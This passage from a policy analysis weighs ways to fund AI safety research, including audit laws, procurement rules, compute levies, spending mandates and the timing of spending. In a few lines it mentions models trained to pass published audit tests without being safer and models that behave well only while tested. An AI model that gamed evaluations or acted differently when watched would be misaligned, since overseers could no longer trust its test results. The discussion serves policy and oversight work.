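| California AB 1405 | Firms selling audits of compliance with state law | Registration, independence and reporting standards | Unregistered audits illegal from 2029 |
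| California SB 813 | The state and auditors that seek the higher status | Criteria for expertise and independence | Criteria due May 2027 |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | External assessment of safety controls | Signed September 2026 |

California may soon go further. A state report of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory safety standards and licensed auditors who would send their unredacted findings to regulators. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that this would need new legislation. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the independent testing would cover every stage from training to deployment. That could create far more work for testers than an annual review of documents.

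The same report recommends making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Few companies now publish the data outsiders need to estimate C, the amount of capabilities research, and this disclosure would provide some of it. The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, though this would make audits more expensive.

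### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Governments can also use their purchasing power against a supplier's safety limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Part of its argument was that today's models aren't reliable enough to control such weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which can keep defence contractors from using it in their military work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

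The contract was worth little to a company of Anthropic's size. The label was a bigger threat because it could cost Anthropic sales to other businesses. Investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, so the pressure evidently didn't stop its growth. A smaller supplier that relied on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

The Pentagon held that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. A military buyer who accepts that position could still use the same contract to remove a supplier's restrictions on use and demand better proof that the model reliably follows orders and doesn't disable its own safeguards. Restrictions on use aren't safety research, so the dispute didn't directly change S/C, the ratio of safety to capabilities research. But it gives other developers a reason to avoid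 restrictions that might anger a powerful customer, and perhaps to avoid research that would justify those restrictions.

The dispute also makes it hard to predict what a purchasing rule will do after a change of policy. M-26-04 requires civilian agencies to collect each model's acceptable-use policy, the kind of document that sets out a developer's restrictions. A government can use that information to choose a careful supplier if it wants safer models, or a more permissive one if it wants fewer limits.

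### When compliance grows but research doesn't

Government rules meant to improve safety may produce paperwork instead. A developer can meet M-26-04's minimum requirements with documents it already has, and can largely satisfy an Illinois auditor by keeping good records of a modest framework. AI agents make this easier because they can draft policies and collect records for a few dollars. If the company counts this work as safety, S/C will appear to rise without any new research.

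Compliance can also take people away from research. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, can't quickly hire more, and needs a tenth of their time to prepare for an audit. Its safety research falls by about 10% unless the audit leads to useful experiments or a larger team.

Cybersecurity certification shows that purchasing rules can reduce harm. Since 2014 Britain has required many government suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic protections such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks. Careful organisations are more likely to get certified, so the certificate doesn't account for the whole difference. The scheme probably works mainly by getting more companies to use protections that already existed. Alignment has few protections that are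 as well proven, so a similar certificate would have far fewer to spread.

Supporters of weak early standards can reply that governments can tighten them later. Illinois requires auditors to follow best practices, which should improve over time, and from 2029 a state agency will recommend updates to the law each year. California must regularly revise its criteria for verification organizations. An early audit law also creates trained auditors and gives them access to companies. A strict standard would be hard to enforce without either.

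This is a good argument for starting early, but a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented. Without a reliable test for deceptive behaviour, a stricter law can only demand more documents about deception. The regulator could announce that a valid test will become compulsory once somebody develops one. This would work like an advance market commitment and invite the same lobbying over the standard, so the regulator would need independent researchers to judge which tests are valid.

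Published audit tests also become less reliable over time, because a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer. Auditors would need hidden tests that they replaced regularly. That is expensive, but unlike a fixed checklist, it would create steady demand for new research.

Auditors must also be willing to report bad results. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's internal research data, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's experts suggested that officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own.

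Pollution control provides strong evidence for this idea. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random rechecks. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The rechecks worked because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. An equally honest AI auditor can still miss a model that behaves well only during tests.

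## Levies and earmarks on AI revenue or compute

A government could charge AI companies to finance a central fund for safety research, much like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors, or it could order the companies to do more of the research themselves. American politicians proposed many taxes on AI in 2026, but under most of these proposals the money would go to displaced workers, households or payments to the public. Most of the proposals that name safety research call for companies to devote a minimum share of their own budgets or compute to it.

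### Levies, mandates, taxes and pledges

An earmarked levy charges companies and reserves the revenue by law for a stated purpose, such as grants for safety research. A spending mandate leaves the money with the company but requires it to spend a set share on safety. General tax revenue goes into the government's budget, and legislators can spend it on anything. With a voluntary pledge, a company sets its own target and usually faces no penalty for missing it.

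| Instrument | Who chooses the research | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked levy | A public body or independent fund | The government cuts its existing safety budget, or companies move the taxed activity |
| Spending mandate | The company | The company relabels ordinary engineering as safety |
| General tax | Legislators, if they fund any | They spend the money on something else |
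| Voluntary pledge | The company | It misses the target or interprets it narrowly |

A company can meet most of a safety spending mandate by relabelling research it already does. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on research, including $600 million on safety, and a new law requires it to spend 15% on safety. The company could move $900 million from capabilities to safety. Or it could move only $200 million and reclassify $700 million of existing capabilities work, such as making a model follow instructions more faithfully. In the second case, it would report a ratio of safety to capabilities research (S/C) of 0.18, but the true ratio would rise only from 0.064 to 0.087.

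Companies can avoid a levy on chips installed in the country by renting chips abroad, but moving chips doesn't help them avoid a levy on sales to domestic customers. American states already compete for data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in 2026 but lost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*, and its governor has paused new applications. A state that taxed chips while its neighbours exempted them would probably lose some data centre construction.

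A government can also offset an earmark by cutting what it already spends on the same purpose. If it spends $200 million a year on safety research and cuts all of it when a levy brings in $1 billion a year for that research, total funding rises by only $800 million. If the levy raises just $200 million, the same cut leaves safety research with no extra money, even though every dollar of the levy is spent as the law requires.

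### Requiring companies to spend a share on safety

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2023, published in *Science* in 2024). The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it describes as comparable to their spending on capabilities. The target is voluntary, with no penalty or auditor to enforce it.

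One-third of Anthropic's estimated $19 billion of research compute in 2026 would be about $6.3 billion, nearly six times a rough estimate of its spending on safety compute. If the full $6.3 billion went to safety research, S/C would rise from 0.064 to 0.5. The actual increase would be smaller, because the one-third also covers ethical use and defences against threats such as AI-enabled influence operations.

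*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes requiring companies to use at least 5% of all their compute for safety research, rising later to perhaps 25%, or to donate that compute to safety nonprofits. Companies would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A separate rule would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers.

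The 5% floor would require Anthropic to increase its safety compute by only about a quarter. Safety used about 6% of its research compute, and research used roughly two-thirds of its total compute, so safety used about 4% of the total. The later shares would require much larger changes. With 70% for customers and 25% for safety, only 5% would remain for capabilities research. S/C would be 5, or effectively 2.5 if the safety work advanced capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as AI Futures Project assumes. Most of the increase in the ratio would come from cutting capabilities research rather than adding safety research.

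The publication requirement is meant to remove companies' incentive to label capabilities research as safety research. AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart, because companies know more about the work than regulators do and most projects mix both. But if a company must publish everything it does with its safety compute, any capabilities research it does there also helps its competitors, while the company alone pays for it. Companies may still keep their newest models and code out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. AI Futures Project would let independent auditors approve redactions, and would start with a minimum safety share small enough that little is lost if companies misuse all of it.

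A mandate that moves compute into safety must take it from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers can lose. If all the extra compute comes from customers, safety's share can rise to 14.8% without delaying new capabilities, which raises the ratio of safety to capabilities compute from 0.10 to 0.30. If it comes from capabilities research instead, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

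In Gan's main calculation, taking compute from capabilities research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers once that research uses more than about 64% of a laboratory's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the compute should come from its capabilities research. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, and a different assumption about how much customers value extra service can reverse the result.

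Gan also finds that safety research should take the largest share early, because knowledge gained early protects against all the later risk. In one of the best schedules, safety starts with more than a third of compute and falls to 5% halfway through the climb in capabilities. AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite, starting at 5% and rising. They disagree largely because Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute, while AI Futures Project wants to test this before demanding much. A regulator could start with a higher floor if it developed its auditing before the dangerous period.

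IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would then receive incentives to move resources into wider use of AI or into safety research. This avoids burdening companies before the danger appears, but the shift toward safety research might come too late to help.

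### Where the money from AI taxes would go

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, groups possible taxes by whether they fall on data centres, chips, data, AI companies or automation, and adds general tax reforms. The aims he lists in his summary include making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities and discouraging layoffs, but not funding safety research. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. A levy on profits would therefore miss them, which is a good reason to tax revenue or compute instead.

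The proposals below are politicians' plans from 2026, except for the windfall clause.

| Proposal | Charge | Use of the money | Safety research named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund bill | One-time 50% tax, paid in stock | Public payments, health care, education, housing | No |
| House bill sponsored by Greg Casar | Tokens or revenue | Jobs, if AI causes mass unemployment | No |
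| Elizabeth Warren's plan | Data centres' energy use | Help for households | No |
| Tom Steyer's plan for California | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | A sovereign wealth fund | No |
| Alex Bores's AI dividend | AI use, plus stakes in AI companies and changes to other taxes | Public payments, retraining, education, safety oversight | Oversight only |
| Windfall clause | A share of extremely large profits | Broad public benefit | Not as the main purpose |

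Sanders's bill would raise by far the most. It covers companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion of stock and pay out 5% a year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Congress could set aside 1% of the payout for safety research, adding $3.5 billion a year. However, Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that the tax would reduce the share prices on which the estimate relies.

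The seven commissioners running the fund would have to promote public safety, among other goals, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. They would also have an interest in the AI companies' profits. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, Senator Angus King calls government ownership a "built-in conflict of interest", because a regulation might reduce the value of the government's shares. A safety fund that depended on AI share prices would have the same problem.

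*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Casar's bill as an insurance policy against unemployment. Warren's tax would help families with rising electricity bills, according to *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* (Jacobs). Bores's proposal comes closest to funding safety, but *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans* (Blockchain.News) gives no amount for safety oversight, which may mean inspectors rather than research.

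Token taxes also need more careful design than their sponsors have given them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Steyer have each proposed one, but Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes most plans for taxing AI as lacking detail. If Steyer's "unit of data" means a token, a tax of a thousandth of a cent would add $10 to the price of a million tokens, more than doubling it for many models. A fixed charge also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. If it starts at 1% of the price, it reaches 10% after a tenfold price drop and 100% after another.

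A tax on token sales could shift research away from safety. An outside safety group that buys tokens for its agents would pay the tax, while a laboratory running the same agents on its own chips would not, unless the law also taxed internal use. Exempting safety research would help, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes collecting the money first and deciding its exact use later. Leaving the use open might make a tax easier to pass, but safety researchers would have to compete with unemployed workers for the revenue.

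The windfall clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is a contract in which an AI company pledges to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. In their illustration, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so payments would start at $118 billion of annual profit. A company earning $500 billion would owe about $3.8 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so payments would probably start too late to fund the safety research that has to be done before profits get that large.

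### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It created a Superalignment team to lead the work. Less than a year later, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

The team never got the promised compute, according to half a dozen people who knew its work and spoke to Fortune (2024). They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. These accounts rely on unnamed people or second-hand reporting, and other safety work at the company might have used more compute. But OpenAI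 has published no figures that would show it kept the promise.

The wording left plenty of room for dispute. One of Fortune's sources said it was unclear whether the promise meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years, as Quartz reported. Because the base was the compute secured by mid-2023, the promise would also shrink as OpenAI grew. If the company's compute doubled every year, the two readings would give the team these shares of the total:

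| Year | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% of the 2023 amount each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A share of 1–2% in the team's only year would fall short of even the weaker reading unless OpenAI's compute had already grown at least two and a half times. One broken promise doesn't prove that all pledges fail, but it suggests that a useful pledge should set a share for each year, apply it to a base that grows with the company, and let an outsider check the records.

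Transferring assets in advance is a stronger commitment than promising future spending. Anthropic has issued nearly 847 million shares, just under 5% of the company, to a public benefit subsidiary, and Mint reports that its board can add up to another 2% each time the share price rises by half. But the subsidiary belongs to Anthropic, so outsiders can't make it spend the money on safety.

### What a 1% levy would raise

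The choice of a levy's base matters as much as its rate. Unconfirmed press reports from August and September put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion a year, based on their recent monthly sales. Their third-quarter revenue suggests a lower figure of about $107 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and OpenAI's was about $10 billion.

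| What the government taxes | Yearly amount | Raised by 1% | Rate needed to raise $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four technology companies' capital spending | $725 billion | $7.25 billion | 0.14% |
| Two laboratories' revenue, as the press reported it | $135 billion | $1.35 billion | 0.74% |
| The same laboratories' third-quarter revenue, times four | $107 billion | $1.07 billion | 0.93% |
| Anthropic's research compute | $19 billion | $190 million | 5.3% |

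A levy on capital spending would raise the most money, but capital spending is a poor target. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than the most advanced models, so a broad compute levy would mainly charge companies that have little to do with the risk. Receipts from a capital spending levy would also be unstable. If companies finished building and halved their capital spending, the levy would bring in half as much, even while their models kept improving. A levy on revenue should be steadier, though a recession or an AI crash would sharply reduce its receipts too.

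Even a levy on research compute would shift the balance mostly through what its proceeds fund. Suppose a laboratory's fixed budget buys 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety. A 1% levy on all research compute would reduce that to about 99 units, and if the laboratory keeps the same split, S/C stays at 0.064. If the proceeds then buy one unit of safety compute elsewhere, the combined ratio rises to about 0.075.

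Existing safety organisations spend about $1 billion a year and would struggle to spend either of the larger sums quickly. The table shows how many organisations like Resolution each sum would support, assuming the same costs for 60 staff as earlier (about $38 million a year with moderate agent use and $127 million with heavy use).

| Annual sum | Moderate agent use | Heavy agent use |
|---|---|---|
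| $1.35 billion | 36 organisations, 2,100 staff | 11 organisations, 640 staff |
| $7.25 billion | 190 organisations, 11,400 staff | 57 organisations, 3,400 staff |

Finding 640 suitable people within a few years seems hard but possible, while finding thousands more when philanthropists are also hiring does not seem possible. A government that wanted to start now could set a low rate, such as 0.1% of revenue, and raise it only as fast as the field can supply supervisors. A $7.25 billion levy would make sense only if much of the money bought expensive compute that those supervisors could use.

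A mandate has an advantage here because the laboratories already have researchers, secure computers and their newest models. Anthropic's compute for all purposes will cost roughly $29 billion this year, so requiring at least 25% of it to go to safety would commit about $7.2 billion at that company alone. But a mandate would also need experts to direct the work, and the company would choose the research questions.

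### What happened to older levies

Britain's gambling levy is the closest model for funding research on an industry's harms. Since April 2025, gambling companies have paid between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, with 20% for research, 30% for prevention and 50% for treatment. Under the previous voluntary system, some companies gave as little as £1, and companies could choose which approved organisations got their money. The research share now goes to a public funder, so companies can no longer reward researchers for favourable findings. Parliament authorised a levy in 2005, but governments relied on donations for another twenty years.

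American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their medicines since 1992. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the Food and Drug Administration's spending on human drugs. The agency can collect them only if Congress also provides a minimum amount from general funds, a protection against diversion that an AI levy could copy. The arrangement has made the funding fairly stable and reviews much faster.

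The US Food and Drug Administration negotiates its drug-review deadlines with the industry every five years, and for the first decade of its user-fee program it couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. An AI levy that paid for both research and approvals could shift money towards whatever gets products to market sooner. Keeping the research fund separate from the regulator's operating budget would reduce that risk.

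The Nuclear Waste Fund shows that collecting money for a purpose doesn't ensure that anyone achieves it. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, about $750 million a year in later years, for a permanent place to store their waste. Congress still had to approve the spending, and political opposition stopped the chosen site at Yucca Mountain. In 2013 a federal court ordered the government to stop charging while it had no workable plan, and the fee fell to zero the next year. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but there is still no permanent storage site, and taxpayers have paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages. The law creating an AI safety levy would need to allow the revenue to be spent without a new vote each year, and a body would need to be ready to make grants before the money arrived.

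### Will companies fall behind?

The competitive argument against a levy is weak when the rate is low. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 11% of revenue, according to thezvi, so a 1% revenue levy would take about an eleventh of it. That is a real cost, but Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 66% of revenue after paying for service to customers, partner fees and marketing. It could pay the levy with a small cut to its research budget. A government can also apply the levy to foreign companies' domestic sales, so that local companies don't lose business at home.

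Large mandates are much harder to defend this way. A laboratory allowed to spend only 5% of its compute on capabilities would lose ground to any foreign rival without such a rule. AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy and fewer ideas to steal. This argument is plausible while America leads, but fails if Chinese laboratories can advance mostly on their own. AI Futures Project wants an international agreement to replace domestic rules as early as possible.

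### Can a regulator measure safety spending?

Anthropic left its safety spending out of its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Gan notes that the company's 6% figure is based on best-effort labels, and that the company doesn't plan compute separately for each workload. Publications are a poor substitute for such figures. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* finds that safety makes up a falling share of Anthropic's published output, but this could mean the company now publishes more about its products.

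These problems are serious for a mandate, because the company being measured labels its own work. They matter less for a levy on revenue, which accountants already audit. A grantmaker must still decide which projects count as safety research, but it can do so one proposal at a time, as CAIS does for its cluster, and can refuse to renew a grant that mostly improved capabilities. A regulator that prefers a mandate could let companies meet it by paying into an independent fund, which would leave the hardest labelling decisions to people who gain nothing by counting too much work as safety research.

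## Spending now or saving for cheaper AI labor

A government that collects a levy, or a foundation that receives a large gift, could invest the money and buy AI labor later, when each dollar may buy more. Saving makes sense if AI labor becomes much cheaper or better, later safety research is still in time, developers sell the labor to outsiders, and nobody else has already paid for the same research. The price of AI labor has fallen quickly on most measures. The case for saving is much weaker for research that also needs experienced people.

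### A break-even rule

Suppose a dollar buys one unit of safety research today. A funder that invests the dollar for a year has 1 + r dollars, where r is the investment return. Each of those dollars buys d times as much research as a dollar does now. There is a chance h that the research comes too late to matter. If it is in time, each unit is worth v times as much as a unit of research today. Saving beats spending if

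(1 + r)·d·(1 − h)·v > 1

With a 10% return, a d of 5 and a 20% chance of being too late, the first three factors multiply to 4.4. Saving is better if v is above 1/4.4, or about 0.23, so the funder would do better to wait even if research lost three-quarters of its value over the year.

A funder following this rule can also end up waiting forever, because if the same figures hold next year, the rule will again favor a year's delay. With d at 5 and v at 1, it would favor delay until the chance of being too late within a year passed 82%. A funder that saves therefore needs to decide in advance when to stop saving, for example once agents can reliably do a particular kind of safety research.

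### How fast AI labor is getting cheaper

The best evidence for a large d comes from benchmarks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, because newer models often write much more before they answer. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

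Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell even faster, by 13-fold a year. It tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks at each date since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, gives an example from the study. Answering a science question with the same accuracy cost $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

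Epoch also found that the price fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by an average of 66% a quarter, and that the fall slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a full year, those rates would cut the price about 75-fold and 5-fold, respectively. A funder may therefore get much of the saving on a new capability by waiting a few months instead of years.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026, Oxford Internet Institute) used a different method and found a much slower fall in prices. It compared the list prices of text and code models with an estimate of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Most of the fall came in steps when cheap new models arrived, and this price didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

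A lower price per token doesn't help much if each task takes more tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data didn't establish any trend. Depending on the months and method, the central estimate is that the price rises 36% a year, rises 120% or falls 38%, and every interval includes both rises and falls. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in an earlier version of the paper.

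These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's index follows list prices across the market. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so they can't confirm or refute Epoch's figure. A safety group that repeats a well-tested task could get close to the faster rate of price decline by switching models every few months, but a group that has built its tools around one company's models would save less.

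The table applies the rule to each estimate, with r at 10% and h at 20%, as if AI labor were the only cost of research. The third row comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses the MIT data and gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

| Estimate | d after one year | Saving pays if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest model for a fixed score | 13 | 0.09 |
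| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 0.23 to 0.11 |
| Better algorithms alone | 3.22 | 0.35 |
| Zhu, list price per token | 1.67 | 0.68 |
| Zhu, price per completed task | unknown | unknown |

All these estimates hold capability constant, but researchers often want the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that forecasts of which tasks AI agents will soon be able to do usually leave out the cost of doing them.

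Redwood Research attributes the higher bills to longer tasks. It estimates that using a model costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge on tasks the model completes half the time, and finds that this share hasn't risen as models improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, likewise notes that harder tasks often need more steps. A funder that waits for the newest models may therefore get more capable labor but also a larger bill.

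Agents may also improve more slowly at research than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than forecasters had projected, and that the gap is widening. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. If the work still needs an employee's judgment next year, cheaper tokens will help less than the first two rows of the table imply.

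### Whether the research will be in time

Developers need time to adopt a safety method before they train the system that requires it. Suppose they will train a dangerous system in two years and need six months to build a new method into their training. Research that starts now has 18 months to produce the method, while research that starts in a year has only six.

Supporters of saving can reply that thousands of cheap agents might do more in six months than today's agents could do in 18. That is plausible for research that agents can split into many parallel experiments, but less so when each experiment depends on the last or when tests need a model to run for weeks.

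AI labor may become cheapest just when research is most likely to come too late. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the fast one, d is 8 and research has a 60% chance of being in time. In the slow one, d is 2 and research is certain to be in time. The averages are still 5 and 80%, but the break-even v rises from 0.23 to 0.27 because the biggest price falls come when research is least likely to be in time.

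### Whether outsiders will be able to buy it

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep selling their models. Building a model and finding uses for it take different skills, so a developer can usually earn more by selling to many customers than by running all their businesses itself. Several companies have enough compute to compete, and outsiders need only one of them to sell a good model. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

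But a developer might stop selling a model that can help with cyberattacks, or sell it only to large customers whose identity it has checked. It might also earn more by using the model for its own research than by selling it. Even if the developer sells the model, outside safety groups would compete with everyone else who wants a system that can do research, so the price could stay high even as the cost of running the model fell.

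In November 2026, Epoch had enough access to the top two models on its capability index to test them on its own work. That is encouraging, though developers may have had better systems that outsiders couldn't use. Anthropic staff were already using an internal model when METR studied the company.

Saving can still work if outsiders always get models six months after the developers do, because the models they can buy still improve every year. But if the delay grows from nothing to six months while the funder waits, a d of 5 falls to the square root of 5, or 2.2, and the break-even v rises to 0.51. A six-month delay also matters more if progress speeds up, because the developers' own models would be further ahead.

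Outsiders may also lose access completely. A 50% chance of that halves the left side of the rule and raises the break-even v from 0.23 to 0.45. Open-weight models offer some protection, since researchers can keep using any they have already downloaded, but the best open models may not be good enough for the hardest research.

### Whether someone else will have paid

Safety research can be worth more if it is done later, when researchers can study the systems that pose the danger. It can also be worth less, because its findings come too late to help other researchers choose better questions, or because other funders and the developers have already done the most useful work. Cheap AI labor makes it more likely that others will have done that work, since they can buy the labor too.

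Suppose doubling the safety research done in a year halves the value of one more unit. If other funders double their spending next year and each dollar buys five times as much, they will fund ten times as much research as now. An extra unit is then worth a tenth as much, so v is 0.1. That is well below the break-even value of 0.23, so the funder should spend now.

On this assumption, the fall in price doesn't affect the choice. A saved dollar buys d times as much research, but everyone else's research also grows by a factor of d, so an extra unit is worth 1/d as much. The choice then depends on how the funder's investment return compares with the growth in other people's spending. With r at 10% and h at 20%, saving is better only if others cut their spending by more than 12%. Outside funding seems far more likely to grow, because Coefficient Giving is expanding and Anthropic's shareholders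 will soon be able to sell their shares.

The value of extra research may fall more slowly. If agents open up many new useful problems, a tenfold increase might reduce v only to 0.5, and saving would look good again. But to justify waiting, a funder has to expect both that AI labor will get cheaper and that enough good problems will remain after everyone else has bought cheap labor.

### Work that can't wait

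So far d has described research that needs only AI labor. If people account for a share s of the cost, and AI labor becomes g times cheaper while people's pay stays the same, then

d = 1/(s + (1 − s)/g)

In the earlier example, a day of research costs $2,000, of which $1,400 pays for the researcher. If g is 5, d is only 1.32 and the break-even v is 0.86. Even free agents would raise d only to 1.43. If g were 5 and researchers' pay also rose by 30% as more funders competed for them, d would fall to 1.03. Saving would then be better than spending now only if v were above 1.10, meaning that research done later would have to be worth more than research done now.

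Funders also can't save people's time for later. Suppose the field in the earlier example, whose ten reviewers can check 5,000 results a year, has $13 million for two years. Each result costs $1,300 this year. Next year tokens cost one-fifth as much, so a result costs $500, including $300 for review.

| Plan | Results this year | Results next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything until next year | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
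| Buy research in both years | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Buy research in both years and train ten reviewers | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

For a single dollar, d is 2.6 and the rule favours waiting unless v is below 0.44. For the whole field, waiting wastes a year of the reviewers' time and leaves $10.5 million they can't use. The best plan spends $6.5 million on research this year, $1.5 million on training and $5 million on research next year. This plan assumes that $150,000 is enough to train a reviewer within a year. That may be optimistic, but a longer training period is a reason to start sooner.

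Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument about organisations. It considers money today worth more than money in two years because organisations need calendar time to hire, expand and plan. It wants to build up organisations now so that they can use the next wave of donations well. It also thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, but believes most of its grants would be worthwhile even if progress took longer.

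This argument is strongest for a new research group and weakest for a group that only wants a larger token budget. It could also fail if an organisation grows too fast and hires people who can't supervise agents well. But if a funder saves all its money until AI labor is excellent, too few groups may know how to use that labor.

### What models of spending recommend

The person who made the estimate of almost $100 billion for AI safety argued informally in 2026 for spending faster now. They accept that buying AI labor could absorb very large sums while AI systems are rapidly improving AI research, though perhaps not $10 billion or more at today's value. But they argue that if funding will grow anyway, money is scarcer now than it will be during that period, so a donor should give sooner.

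The argument also assumes very high investment returns. Its estimate of about $2 billion for the present cost of spending $1 billion a year for eight years requires investments to grow by nearly 50% a year. A return that high would normally favour saving. With r at 50%, h at 20% and no fall in the price of research, the break-even v is 0.83, so the recommendation to spend now depends on later money being plentiful enough to push v below that.

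Two older models estimate what share of their money safety funders should spend each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay by Dickens, assumes that nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how much research will make it safe. In its model, all safety donors together choose each decade how much to spend and how much to invest.

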